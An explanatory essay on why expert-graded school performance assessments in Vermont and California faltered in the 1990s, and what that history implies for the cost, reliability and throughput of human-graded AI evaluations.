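# What the end of 1990s school performance tests predicts for expert-graded AI evaluations

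## Open-ended tests, expert graders and the terms used to judge them

In the early 1990s, several US states began to test schoolchildren with essays, hands-on tasks and folders of classwork, all graded by people. Until then, states had relied mostly on multiple-choice tests, which a machine can score. Most of the new programs had ended or shrunk by the mid-2000s. Some evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) now work in much the same way. A model writes a report or completes a freelance job, and experts judge the quality of the work. Whether these evaluations will last depends on what ended the school programs and whether the same causes apply to AI evaluation.

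### The school programs

A performance assessment is a test in which the test-taker produces a piece of work, such as an essay, an experiment or a report, and someone judges its quality. A portfolio is a collection of a student's work, built up over months and then used as evidence of achievement. Stecher's *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform* traces the idea to the artist's portfolio. In the best-studied school programs, a portfolio held roughly three to seven pieces, mostly from ordinary class assignments, and students helped choose them. Graders worked from a rubric, a written guide that describes what each score level requires.

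Reformers preferred such tests because they thought multiple choice harmed teaching. NCREL, a regional education laboratory, complained that tests of recall had narrowed the curriculum to match. Teachers had students practice picking the best answer about artificially short texts instead of inventing their own questions and answers. Many reformers believed that "what you test is what you get", a phrase Stecher quotes. They expected teachers to teach to the test anyway, so they wanted the state to set a test worth teaching to.

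Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, for a study of testing with an emphasis on new methods. The resulting report, *Testing in American Schools* (1992), called these methods attractive but warned of drawbacks. *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards in Performance Assessment* (1994) was stricter, holding that performance assessments had to meet the ordinary requirements of accuracy and fairness. Industry and the armed forces had long used such assessments, and schools were adopting them because they promised better teaching. The new tests therefore had to improve teaching and also produce trustworthy scores. Stecher's review of five portfolio programs suggests that they did much better at improving teaching, and that they took a lot of teachers' time.

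In *Performance Assessment 2.0*, Wei, Pecheone and Wilczak (2014) compared nine programs using published research, state documents and interviews with 30 people, including designers of the tests. They are not neutral, because they are based at the Stanford Center for Assessment, Learning, and Equity, which develops performance assessments and advises states and districts that have committed to using them. Their view that the technical problems of the 1990s "have been largely overcome" therefore deserves some suspicion. Their dates are less open to bias but not always consistent. They give the start of Rhode Island's program as 2011 in the summary and 2001 in the introduction.

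| State | Program | Years in Wei and colleagues | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | California Learning Assessment System (CLAS) | 1993–1994 | Ended |
| Connecticut | Connecticut Mastery Test (CMT) and Connecticut Academic Performance Test (CAPT) | 1985 (CMT) and 1994 (CAPT) to "present" | Ended in stages by 2018 |
| Kentucky | Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) | 1991–1998 | Ended |
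| Maryland | Maryland School Performance Assessment Program (MSPAP) | 1991–2002 | Ended |
| Nebraska | School-based Teacher-led Assessment and Reporting System (STARS) | 2001–2009 | Ended |
| Several states | New Standards Project | 1991–1999 | Ended |
| Rhode Island | Rhode Island Diploma System | 2001 or 2011 to "present" | Continues |
| Vermont | Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program | 1991–2004 | Ended |
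| Wyoming | Body of Evidence | 2001 to "present" | Ended in 2015 |

"Present" here means 2014, and two of the three states with that entry have since stopped. In the 2014–15 school year, Connecticut replaced the CMT and CAPT in English and mathematics with the Smarter Balanced tests, which came from a consortium of states (Connecticut State Department of Education, *Smarter Balanced in Connecticut*, 2015). The CMT and CAPT science tests continued until Wentzell told superintendents that the state would not give them in spring 2018 (*Science Waiver Approval and Revised Summative Calendar*, 2017). Wyoming had required students to show proficiency on district assessments to graduate. It dropped that rule on March 9, 2015 and now requires students to complete courses (Lindsey, *Legislative Changes Related to District Assessment System Requirements*, 2015).

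The Rhode Island Department of Education still requires every student to complete at least one performance-based assessment for a diploma. Each district sets its own scoring criteria, so this is a local graduation requirement, not a state test that compares schools. Local grading alone does not explain why the requirement has lasted, since Nebraska and Wyoming also left much of the assessment to schools and districts, and their programs still ended.

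An end date in the table does not always mean that every open-ended task disappeared. Stecher reports that Kentucky kept its writing portfolios when it redesigned its tests in 1998–99. The Smarter Balanced tests also contain some performance tasks.

### Terms for judging a test

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. If a mathematics test consists of long word problems, a low score may come from weak reading, so it is poor evidence that the student is bad at mathematics. Score inflation is a failure of validity in which scores rise more than the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, students who have rehearsed a test's essay topic will score higher without having become better writers.

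Reliability means consistency. Lee and Harris (2025) explain it in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* by imagining that a test is repeated with different tasks, with different graders or on different days. A student's average score over all these repetitions is the "true score", and measurement error is the difference between that average and the score the student actually got. A reliability coefficient measures how consistently a procedure ranks the same people or the same work, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. Traub and Rowley (1991) give the example of 199 eighth graders who took two mathematics tests designed to be equally difficult. Many students got similar scores on both, but a few scored much higher on the second. The coefficient would be close to 1 if every student had kept the same rank, and close to 0 if the two rankings had been unrelated.

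Reliability coefficients between 0 and 1 are easy to overrate. Stecher notes that when two sets of graders correlate at 0.50, one set of scores predicts only 25 percent of the variance in the other. Vermont's graders reached about that level on single pieces of work in 1993. Coefficients also depend on which sources of error the investigator chooses to count, because, as Lee and Harris stress, there is no universally correct definition of a repetition. For example, a coefficient for two graders who read the same essay doesn't measure how much the student's score would have changed on another topic.

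Exact agreement is a simpler measure, the share of cases in which two graders give the same score. Two graders who match on 60 essays out of 100 have an exact agreement of 60 percent. Some of that agreement may be due to chance. Two graders who give only 2s and 3s, at random and in equal numbers, will match half the time. Exact agreement can also differ from the reliability coefficient. A grader who always gives one point less than a colleague never gives the same score, but ranks the students in the same order. Neither measure reveals a bias that both graders share. If both reward neat handwriting, they may agree perfectly, which is why Lee and Harris treat systematic bias in graders as a threat to validity and not to reliability.

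Task-sampling error arises because a person or model does better on some tasks than on others, and a test uses only a few. A student who has read about volcanoes will look like a strong scientist if the only task is about volcanoes. Adding graders would not help, because the error comes from the choice of topic. Multiple-choice tests have less of this error because they can include dozens of short questions, whereas performance tasks take so long that each student can do only a few. Linn, in *Educational Assessment*, pointed out early on that performance depends heavily on the particular task.

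Matrix sampling is a partial remedy. The state gives different tasks to different students, which lets it measure a school well but not each student. For example, 27 students might each do one of nine tasks, with three students per task. Wei and colleagues note that the test covers more of the curriculum in less time, but that students' individual scores are not comparable.

A school's average score can be precise even when the individual scores are not, so a state can learn a good deal about a school from a test that reveals very little about each student. Suppose that 100 students each do one task, scored from 0 to 100, and that luck with the task and the grader typically moves a score up or down by 10 points. A student who deserves a 60 can then easily get a 50 or a 70, so if the pass mark is 65, luck decides whether this student passes. In the school's average, most of the good and bad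 luck cancels out. If the 100 errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 10 divided by the square root of 100, which is 1 point.

The errors have to be independent. If all 100 students do the same task and it is unusually hard, the average will be too low, and testing more students on that task will not fix it. The same is true if one harsh grader scores all the work. Matrix sampling reduces the first problem by giving different students different tasks.

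### How an AI evaluation works

The basic procedure for evaluating an AI model is similar to a school test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the usual parts. The evaluator writes a set of tasks, each with an input and criteria for success, and gives them to the model. For longer tasks, the model also gets tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and works through many steps. Each attempt is called a trial. A grader then scores what the model produced or did. If the task was to book a flight, the grader can check whether a reservation exists in the database instead of relying on the model's message that the booking is complete.

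Models behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators run several trials of each task. A model that succeeds in 75 percent of trials will succeed three times in a row about 42 percent of the time. Repeated trials correspond to Lee and Harris's repeated testing days. They don't reduce task-sampling error, because the tasks stay the same.

There are three ways to score the output. The cheapest uses an answer key or a program. In an example from Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a model labels 1,000 tweets as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and a few lines of code compare its labels with those that people assigned beforehand. For programming tasks, the evaluator can run the model's code against a set of tests. This kind of scoring is fast and repeatable, but it works poorly for good answers that nobody expected. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking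 test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline's policy to get the customer a better result, and that the test counted this as a failure.

An automated grader is software, today usually a language model, that scores open-ended work in place of a person. The evaluator gives it a rubric and the work, and it returns a score. It can grade large amounts of free-form text, but its scores can change from run to run, and evaluators need to compare them with human scores before relying on them.

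The remaining method is for a human expert to read and judge the work, as professionals do in GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from paid occupations. Anthropic calls the quality of human grading the "gold standard" but says it is expensive, slow and often requires many experts. Even with automated graders, some experts are still needed to produce human scores for comparison. The video-editing company Descript, one of Anthropic's examples, switched from manual grading to language-model graders but kept periodic human checks.

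Anthropic's guide for developers recommends using many questions with automated grading over fewer questions graded by hand, even if each question is slightly less informative. A 2026 version of the guide described human grading as the most flexible method and high in quality, but slow and expensive, and advised developers to "avoid if possible." The old case for multiple-choice tests in schools was similar. However, the advice is for companies that build products on a language model, and it probably isn't meant as a policy for testing whether a new model is dangerous.

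### Budget and throughput

Expert grading faces two pressures in both histories. The simpler one is financial, since people cost more than machines for every piece of work they grade. Rothman (2015), in *Performance Assessment 2.0*, a column about the report by Wei and colleagues, lists cost among the reasons the school programs ended. The federal No Child Left Behind law of 2002 required states to test all students in grades 3 through 8 in reading and mathematics, and the cost of human scorers made performance assessments hard to afford on that scale. California's test, Kentucky's KIRIS and the New Standards Project had all ended before 2000, so the table does not quite support Rothman's statement that "just about all" of the programs ended after the law. Both Rothman and the report also cite politics and technical quality, and the early closures are a good reason to take those causes seriously.

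Throughput is the pressure to deliver results for more test-takers, sooner. No Child Left Behind added grades and students, and it also called for every student's score by autumn each year. Money pays for more graders, but throughput is a separate pressure from cost, because a state may have the funds and still fail to recruit and train enough graders in time. In AI, the test-takers are models, and experts have to grade a fresh set of work whenever a new one comes out. According to Anthropic, product teams without ready-made evaluations then face weeks of testing, while competitors who have them can switch to the new model in days.

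## Grader disagreement in Vermont's portfolio program

Vermont's portfolio program had its first crisis because teachers who graded the same student's work often gave it different scores. After the first statewide year, the state withheld most of the results it had planned to publish. The evidence is detailed because RAND, a nonprofit research organization, evaluated the program from its pilot year. RAND had also advised the state on the program since 1988, so it was not entirely independent.

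### How the program worked

Vermont had no regular statewide test before the portfolio program. The original plan covered writing and mathematics in grades 4 and 11 (Education Week, 1988), but by the first full year, 1991–92, the program covered grades 4 and 8 instead. State officials wanted to avoid the damage to teaching that they saw in states with conventional tests and to let teachers keep control of their lessons, so committees of teachers wrote the rubrics.

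For the writing portfolio, each student collected six to eight pieces and named one as the best. A teacher scored the best piece from 1 to 4 on five criteria (purpose, organization, details, voice and usage), then scored the rest of the portfolio as a set on the same five. In mathematics, students submitted five to seven "best pieces", and teachers scored each piece from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. Four concerned problem solving, such as whether the student understood the task, and three concerned communication, such as the use of mathematical language. A formula combined the scores for the pieces into one score per criterion. The state did not add the scores for different criteria together, because it wanted teachers to see where students were strong or weak.

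Students also took the Uniform Test, a standardized test. In writing, it set one essay question for everyone in a grade.

Richard Mills, Vermont's education commissioner, defended the program's tight schedule in Education Week (1992) by saying that to put something three or four years into the future "is like never." Some details of the mathematics scoring were still unsettled in the spring of 1992, a few months before the first statewide year ended.

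### How much the teachers disagreed

*The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues, 1993) compared two teachers' scores for the same portfolios. The full study, *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1993), used 1,903 fourth-grade and 750 eighth-grade writing portfolios, and 803 fourth-grade and 344 eighth-grade mathematics portfolios. The student's own teacher scored each writing portfolio first, and a teacher from another classroom scored it again without seeing the first score. Both mathematics scores came from teachers who did not teach the student.

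Average reliability coefficients for a single criterion ranged from 0.33 to 0.43. On the Uniform Test of writing, which used the same five criteria, they were 0.75 in grade 4 and 0.67 in grade 8. Two teachers gave the same score to slightly under half of the best pieces in writing and to about 60 percent of the mathematics portfolios.

Teachers gave their own fourth-graders' best pieces an average score of 2.86, and the independent teachers gave the same pieces 2.82, so favoritism was not the problem. The two groups disagreed about which students had done good work.

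Koretz and colleagues suggested three causes but could not say which mattered most. The rubrics were complicated, and a mathematics grader had to keep 28 score levels in mind. Training was uneven, and RAND heard that many writing teachers had learned that a score within one point was "close enough". The tasks also varied widely. Koretz and colleagues counted 154 different tasks in 100 mathematics portfolios from six classrooms, so teachers had to compare different students' answers to different problems. On the Uniform Test, trainers could show graders sample answers to the exact question. However, a contractor hired the graders for that test, so the common question may not explain the whole difference in agreement.

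Vermont could have trained fewer graders more thoroughly. Koretz told Rothman (*RAND Study Finds Serious Problems in Vt. Portfolio Program*, 1992) that Pittsburgh had reached much higher agreement with a small number of highly trained graders. Vermont trained as many teachers as possible because it also wanted them to learn from the grading.

Most individual grading errors cancel out in a statewide average, so Koretz's verdict, "If you're not rating reliably, you're not rating," is too strong for those averages. The average fourth-grade score for mathematical language, for example, was 1.7, with a margin of error of only 0.05. But the state had wanted to publish the share of students at each score level, and these shares were misleading even for the whole state. Random errors move some students away from the middle of the scale, so too many get extreme scores. On the criterion of understanding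 the task, 17 percent of fourth-graders received a 2, while RAND estimated that only about 8 percent deserved one. The state published only statewide results that year and dropped its plan to report on groups of districts.

### Agreement by chance

The mathematics teachers agreed on scores more often than the writing teachers did, but their reliability coefficients were no better. Teachers agree by chance more often when most students get the same score. Three of RAND's comparisons show this.

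| Scores compared | Same score from both teachers | Expected by chance | Reliability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 writing, "Details", best piece | 45% | about 35% | 0.35 |
| Grade 4 mathematics, "Procedures", single pieces | 56% | 45% | 0.33 |
| Grade 8 mathematics, "Outcomes", whole portfolio | 89% | 85% | 0.35 |

"Outcomes" is the extreme case. On this criterion, teachers judged whether students had gone beyond solving the problem, for example by finding a general rule. A score of 1 meant that they had not. Two teachers scored 253 of these portfolios. The first gave a 1 to 233 of them (92 percent), a 2 to about 7 percent, a 3 to 1 percent and a 4 to none.

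If each teacher gives 92 percent of portfolios a 1, 7 percent a 2, and 1 percent a 3, then shuffling the second teacher's scores randomly among the portfolios would still produce matching scores about 85 percent of the time. The probability that a portfolio gets a 1 from both teachers is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.846. For two 2s it is 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.005, and for two 3s it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The teachers' actual scores matched about 89 percent of the time, which is four percentage points above chance out of a possible 15.

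The reliability coefficient is low because the scores barely varied. The first teacher gave only about 20 portfolios more than a 1, and the second teacher agreed on the score for fewer than half of those. The other 233 students may well have deserved their 1s, but when nearly everyone gets the same score, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that teachers can tell better work from worse.

### The effect of combining criteria

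RAND also calculated how reliable scoring would have been if the state had given each student a total instead of separate scores. For the writing portfolio, excluding the best piece, adding the five criteria raised the coefficient from 0.34 to 0.45 in grade 4 and from 0.43 to 0.58 in grade 8. In fourth-grade mathematics, replacing the state's formula with a simple average across pieces raised it from 0.33 to 0.44, and averaging across the criteria as well raised it to 0.57. A total is more reliable because some errors cancel, as when a teacher scores a student's organization too harshly and the details too generously.

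The gain would have been much larger if each teacher's errors had been independent across the five writing criteria. If the criteria had also all measured the same quality, the Spearman-Brown formula, the usual one for combining scores, would give (5 × 0.34) / (1 + 4 × 0.34), or 0.72, for grade 4, compared with the actual figure of 0.45.

The difference arose because teachers who liked a portfolio tended to score it high on everything. In fourth-grade writing, the same teacher's scores on two different criteria correlated at 0.57 on average. Two teachers' scores correlated at only 0.34 on the same criterion and 0.29 on different criteria. A teacher's score for details therefore predicted that teacher's score for organization better than another teacher's score for organization did.

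These correlations almost exactly explain the 0.45. With five criteria, there are 25 ways to pair a score from one teacher with a score from the other, and the average correlation across these pairs is 0.30. The same average within one teacher's scores is 0.66, counting each criterion's correlation with itself as 1. If all the scores are equally spread out, the correlation between the two teachers' totals is the first average divided by the second, or about 0.46.

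Totals hide a student's particular weaknesses, but Vermont would have lost little by using them, because the separate scores barely distinguished one writing skill from another. After Koretz and colleagues corrected for disagreement between teachers, nearly all the correlations between writing criteria were close to 1.

### Better training and its limits

For 1992–93 the state brought the graders together at one site for five days in June. Twice a day they scored pieces that already had scores, then discussed their disagreements. *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year* (Koretz, Klein and colleagues, 1993) found that reliability improved clearly in mathematics but very little in writing. The table gives the reliability coefficients for total scores, which combine all the criteria and pieces.

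| Total score | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Evaluators often consider a reliability of 0.80 reasonably strong for a performance assessment, and eighth-grade mathematics nearly reached it. But the state wanted to report scores for separate mathematics criteria, and the reliability of those scores averaged only 0.57 and 0.65.

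RAND concluded that the writing program needed a redesign. Writing should have been the easier subject to grade, and there was some evidence that other programs had graded writing portfolios reliably. One of Vermont's required categories allowed a poem, a short story or a personal narrative, which are hard to grade with one rubric. RAND suggested narrower types of writing and simpler rubrics, perhaps one for each type.

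Mills defended the writing scores by telling Viadero (1993), in *RAND Urges Overhaul in Vt.'s Pioneering Writing Test*, that in 90 percent of cases the disagreement was "off by only one point". This is weak evidence of agreement, because on a 4-point scale most scores would be that close by chance. For the "Details" scores in fourth-grade writing in 1992, about 92 percent of the teachers' scores were within one point of each other, compared with about 83 percent if the scores had been shuffled at random.

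A later report, *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994), tested whether the disagreement came from random causes such as fatigue. Teachers regraded a few portfolios after two days. In fourth-grade writing, the same teacher's two total scores correlated at 0.83, compared with 0.56 for different teachers' totals. Some teachers recognized the portfolios, though they said they didn't remember the scores. The most likely explanation is that each teacher had a fairly stable idea of good writing and that these ideas differed. More training could in principle have brought them closer together.

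Even if graders had agreed perfectly, the scores would have had other problems. Students did better on some mathematics tasks than on others, so a total score would have needed more than 25 pieces, each graded by at least two teachers, to reach a reliability of 0.85. Students also worked under different rules, so a high score could reflect a generous policy on help. In 1993, about 70 percent of fourth-grade teachers banned help from parents and other outsiders on the best pieces, but only 39 percent of eighth-grade teachers did. Some teachers required revisions, and others didn't allow them.

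The published comparisons also revealed little. The state released 1993 results for supervisory unions, which are groups of school districts. In fourth-grade mathematics, 48 of the 58 unions with enough data had averages within 0.1 point of the state average. Under RAND's more cautious assumptions, only five differed from it by more than chance could explain. RAND had advised against releasing writing scores below the state level, but Viadero reports that the state released scores at that level for both writing and mathematics.

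### The "worthwhile burden"

Although the scores were poor measurements, many teachers and principals thought the program was improving lessons. RAND interviewed 77 principals and surveyed teachers after the first statewide year, and Rothman (1992) reported the results in *Portfolios a ‘Worthwhile Burden’, Vt. Educators Say in Study*. Teachers reported spending about six hours a week on the portfolios, and 86 percent of principals called the program burdensome. Yet more than three-quarters of the mathematics teachers said they now spent more time on problem-solving strategies. More than 80 percent had changed their opinion of students' mathematical ability, at least a little, after seeing the portfolios.

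The best evidence that schools supported the program is that many voluntarily extended portfolios beyond the required grades and subjects. Nearly half of the principals said in 1992 that their schools had done so, and more than 70 percent said so a year later.

The evidence that students learned more is weaker, because RAND did not measure learning directly and relied on teachers' and principals' opinions. In 1993, 51 percent of mathematics teachers said students were learning mathematics better because of the portfolios, and 9 percent said worse. Only about half of the state's mathematics teachers in these grades answered that survey. Many also reported a drawback, as 65 percent of fourth-grade teachers and 54 percent of eighth-grade teachers were spending less time on computation.

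Teachers valued being able to choose tasks that suited their classes and decide how much help each student needed, but this freedom also made the scores hard to compare. Standard tasks and rules would have improved the measurements but taken away some of that freedom. One teacher complained that "the state wants portfolios to be scored like a bubble test". RAND had warned officials in 1988 that their goals called for different designs.

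Still, poor agreement could hurt teaching too, because teachers who disagree about what counts as a clear explanation will give students contradictory advice about how to write one. The teaching benefits are therefore not a complete answer to the criticism of the scores.

### The end of the program

Vermont persisted despite the first bad results. In December 1992, days before RAND released its reliability report, the state board voted to request $841,000 for the program, double its existing budget. The board's chairman called the findings "a little setback".

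A more important change came in November 1996, when the board voted to add mandatory standardized tests to the voluntary portfolios. Education Week (1996) put the cost of the plan at $1.8 million and reported that officials expected the tests to strengthen the portfolio program. The state had been collecting portfolios from participating schools every year. Under the new plan, it would take a random sample of work from 20 percent of students (Education Week, 1996).

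The portfolio program lasted until 2004. Wei and colleagues write that the programs of the 1990s reached sufficient agreement between graders after several years, so poor agreement alone probably did not end Vermont's. The program more likely ended because Vermont had not designed it to produce the comparable scores for individual students that No Child Left Behind required in many more grades after 2002. The portfolios covered two grades, and the state had never planned to report individual scores from them. Wei and colleagues also name Vermont as a state where portfolios were hard to compare because teachers chose the tasks and students had help. Better grader training could not have solved any of these problems. This explanation is inferred from the program's design and the law's requirements, but it fits the dates better than the early scoring failure does.

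Wei and colleagues say that reports of poor agreement in the program's early years fed a general skepticism about performance tasks. In its summary, *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1994), RAND judged the program "largely unsuccessful so far" at providing good data, but noted promising effects on teaching and a modest improvement in mathematics.

Critics reported RAND's findings less carefully. After RAND had stopped advising the state, the Los Angeles Times commentary *‘Leading the Nation’--Where?* repeated the finding that most planned uses of the first scores had to be abandoned. It called the later improvements "slight" and "trivial", words that RAND had used about writing, not mathematics. It also said that RAND had found only "limited evidence from other programs that reliable scoring of writing portfolios is practical". In the 1993 report, RAND had used that evidence to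 argue nearly the opposite, that reliable scoring seemed possible elsewhere and so Vermont's own design was probably at fault.

The early results did lasting damage to the program's reputation, at least among its critics, but schools still adopted portfolios more widely, and the program survived for more than another decade. The results may have had a larger effect on how the state used the portfolios. From 1996 it planned to rely on standardized tests to show whether students met its standards, which made the portfolios easier to drop.

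## California's test and the demand for individual scores

California's 1991 testing law promised individual student scores, which Vermont never planned to produce from its portfolios. In September 1994, Governor Pete Wilson gave the state's failure to deliver these scores as his main reason for ending the California Learning Assessment System (CLAS) after two rounds of testing.

### One law with three purposes

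CLAS replaced another state test, the California Assessment Program. The new test was supposed to follow the state's curriculum guidelines, use performance tasks, and report on individual students as well as schools and districts. Kirst and Mazzeo (1996), in *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Of State Assessment In California 1993-96*, describe how its three main political backers wanted different things from it. Wilson wanted individual scores, so that parents would know more and the state could hold teachers to account. State Senator Gary Hart wanted to judge schools by their results and free them from regulation in return. Bill Honig, then state superintendent, cared most about performance tasks tied to the curriculum.

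The law's wording allowed all three to support it. It required individual results before any expansion of performance assessment, except where performance assessments were "an integral part" of the system for producing those results. Honig's department read the exception as permission to develop performance tasks first.

The backers also knew that the technology was immature. *Policymakers' Views of Student Assessment* (McDonnell, 1994) reports interviews with 34 national and state policymakers, including some in California, in 1991 and 1992. Those who favored the new tests took the experts' technical warnings seriously but expected to fix the problems while the tests were in use. They were more worried about losing political support if they waited.

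In spring 1993, about a million students in grades 4, 8 and 10 took CLAS tests in reading, writing and mathematics. In mathematics they had to explain how they reached their answers. In a sample reading test that Kirst and Mazzeo reprint, students read Emma Lazarus's poem about the Statue of Liberty, give their first reaction, interpret the phrase "Mother of Exiles", and draw what the speaker or a listener might think and feel. Graders scored each paper from 1 to 6, and each school learned what percentage of its students had reached each level. A score of 3 or below roughly corresponded to a failing grade on a conventional test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *About the Tests*.

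### Scoring half the papers

The state was short of time and money in the first year, so it scored only a sample of each school's papers. It paid about 2,000 teachers $100 a day to do the work in the summer of 1993. They scored 48.7 percent of the tests and left about 1.5 million answer sheets unread, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scoring of School Tests Found to Be Inaccurate* (1994).

The state scored very few papers from some schools. At Roosevelt Elementary in Indio, 169 students took the mathematics test. The state scored four of their papers and reported that everyone at the school was at the lowest level. At Terrace Hills Junior High, the mathematics results came from two papers out of 350. State officials blamed answer sheets that the contractor had lost, sheets that arrived damaged, and split batches that made a school seem to have fewer students than it did.

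The newspaper's most striking number was less reliable. It reported that the state had broken its own sampling rules more than 11,000 times, in about half of all cases. William Dawson, the acting state superintendent, replied that the Times had relied on a draft with mislabeled columns. He said the figures showed how many papers to pull for possible scoring, and that officials had expected to lose some of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Expert Panel to Scrutinize Test Scoring* (1994) used that reading and reported 878 cases, about 4 percent of the samples, in which the number of papers scored was at least 20 percent below the number pulled.

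The worst cases were problems whichever side of this dispute was right. The Times had found 148 results based on fewer than a quarter of the tests taken, and a later review found serious shortfalls at about 250 schools, or 3 percent. The state scored more papers for those schools and corrected their results. For 1994, it promised to score every paper in grades 4 and 8.

### The Cronbach panel

In April 1994, Dawson asked three statistical experts to review the scoring. Their chairman was Lee Cronbach, a retired Stanford professor and one of the best-known specialists in educational measurement. Cronbach recalls in *A Valedictory* that he had retired from another testing committee in early March 1994, shortly before the news stories about CLAS appeared.

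The panel objected to how the state had designed the sample and carried out the plan, but not to the decision to score a sample, which had drawn the most criticism. According to Cronbach, the legislature shared the blame because it had made school reports on the 1993 tests a condition of funding before the state had properly tried out the tests or its procedures for handling so many papers.

The panel concluded that "few school-level reports in 1993 had adequate reliability". *Wilson Vows Veto To Block Test Program* (Olson, 1994) reports that the panel attributed this to problems inherent in performance assessment, so better sampling would not have been enough to fix it. Each student did only one or two performance tasks, and only one person scored each response.

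The panel also found that the graders of the 1993 writing tests differed substantially from one another, although the program had publicly claimed that its scoring was accurate. A technical report from December 1992, months before the first statewide test, contained tables of grading errors from pilot studies. Cronbach thought the program should have treated these tables as a warning, but it had "filed" them "without interpretation". Vermont withheld most of its first results because of RAND's reliability figures, while California published scores for individual schools despite having comparable evidence before its first test.

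The state planned to give eighth-graders individual scores in 1994, and the panel advised against it because the errors for a single student were likely to be too large. More tasks and second readings would have reduced those errors but raised the scoring cost per student. The panel also pointed out that a design that works well for schools can be unfair to individuals, because the scores of students who get different tasks aren't comparable. Dawson decided to release individual scores only for schools where the state had verified that they were reliable.

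The panel did not recommend ending the program. It was cautiously optimistic about the 1994 school reports, and the National Research Council, which reprinted the panel's report, quoted its view that "all the shortcomings of CLAS-1993 can be remedied". But Kirst and Mazzeo note that the panel also wanted future school-level tests to run on an experimental basis, which was hard to reconcile with using the results to hold schools accountable.

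### Why the published margins of error were too small

The state gave schools a standard error for each result, meaning the typical size of its chance error, but the version that newspapers received left these out. Cronbach thought the standard errors were calculated incorrectly, and he used the results of a school he called Golden Poppy to explain why.

The state had scored 109 of the school's pupils. It reported that 54 percent of them were at level 3, with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. This comes from the usual formula for a percentage in a random sample, √(pq/n), where p is the share of pupils at the level, q is the share not at the level and n is the number of pupils scored:

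√(0.54 × 0.46 / 109) ≈ 0.048

If the state had drawn another 109 papers from a large group of similar pupils, the share at level 3 would typically have changed by a few percentage points. The formula measures this chance variation.

One fault was that the state calculated a separate standard error for each of the six levels. A pupil who doesn't score at level 3 must score at another level, so the six errors are linked and hard to interpret separately. The panel preferred to report the share of pupils at or above a given level. At Golden Poppy, 27 percent were at level 4 or higher, and the same formula gives a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points.

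The more serious fault was that the formula covers only the choice of pupils. The test was supposed to measure reading in general, so the panel insisted the standard error also include task-sampling error and other errors of measurement. For example, if Golden Poppy's teachers had recently taught a poem much like the one on the test, many pupils would have done better than usual, and the spread of their scores would not have revealed it. If shared luck of this kind typically moved the result by 6 points (an invented figure), the total standard error for level 3 would be √(4.8² + 6²), or about 7.7 points instead of 4.8.

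Even the panel was slow to apply its own principle, and for several weeks it considered a formula that reduces the standard error when the sample includes a large part of the grade. If Golden Poppy had 218 pupils in the grade and the state scored half of them, the standard error for level 4 or higher would fall from 4.3 points to 3.0. If the state scored all of them, it would be zero. A standard error of zero would be correct if the choice of pupils were the only source of error, but it makes no sense for a test that gives each pupil one or two tasks and has each response read once. Scoring every paper, as the state promised to do in grades 4 and 8, would have fixed the problem the newspapers had found but left the errors from tasks and graders.

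The panel eventually rejected the formula, but it never agreed on every detail of a replacement. Cronbach wrote that finding a proper replacement "strained to the limit the competence of the supposedly expert panel". Few school principals or parents could have noticed the mistake in the original formula.

### Objections to the questions

Much of the public anger was about the tests' content, not their statistics. Some parents and religious groups said that the tests asked children about their feelings and family lives, and others complained that the tests neglected grammar, spelling and punctuation. The state kept the questions secret so that it could reuse them, which made rumors hard to disprove. In one widely repeated story, a test question was about a barber who thinks of slitting a customer's throat. *Model Exam in Calif. Is Target Of New Attacks* (Diegmueller, 1994) reports that an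 educator who had seen the test said there was no such question.

People on the other side accused officials of censorship for removing passages by the writers Alice Walker and Annie Dillard. Then, in March 1994, the first school scores came out, and some schools in wealthy areas that had done well on earlier tests did badly. Conservative groups sued. A judge in San Bernardino County temporarily stopped districts there from giving the test, and another in Sacramento ruled that the parents who had sued could keep their children out of it.

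Despite the loud opposition, only six of the state's more than 1,000 districts refused to give the test, as Diegmueller (1994) reported in *Gov. Wilson Freezes Funds for Calif. Testing System*. When the state displayed the 1993 questions in July, many worried parents found them less objectionable than they had expected. But Kirst and Mazzeo note that the test's designers had not included anyone from the religious and conservative groups most likely to object, so nobody had raised these complaints while the questions were easy to change.

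In late May, Wilson froze $26.4 million meant for the program and asked the state auditor to examine it. He said he would release the money once the legislature had dealt with his concerns, so the freeze was more a way to pressure the legislature than a separate cause of the program's end.

### The veto

The legislature responded with a bill by Hart that met most of the objections. It banned questions about personal beliefs on family life, sex, morality and religion, let parents withdraw their children, and gave the public a larger role in developing the tests. It also required a mix of performance tasks, short answers and multiple choice. On individual scores, it asked only for reliable results within five years. The Assembly passed it 41 to 28 on party lines, with the minimum number of votes needed. Even the state Board of Education, which Wilson had appointed, urged him to sign it, according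 to the Los Angeles Times' editorial *Clas Act*.

Wilson vetoed the bill on September 27. *Fate of Calif. Testing Unclear After Wilson's Veto* (Olson, 1994) reports his two main reasons, which were that students would have no individual scores until at least 1999 and that the test did not assess basic skills enough. He proposed commercial multiple-choice tests for individual scores, because a student can answer many more such questions in a class period. The panel's findings supported part of his argument, since CLAS could not yet produce reliable scores for individuals, but they gave no reason to stop using it to improve the measurement of schools.

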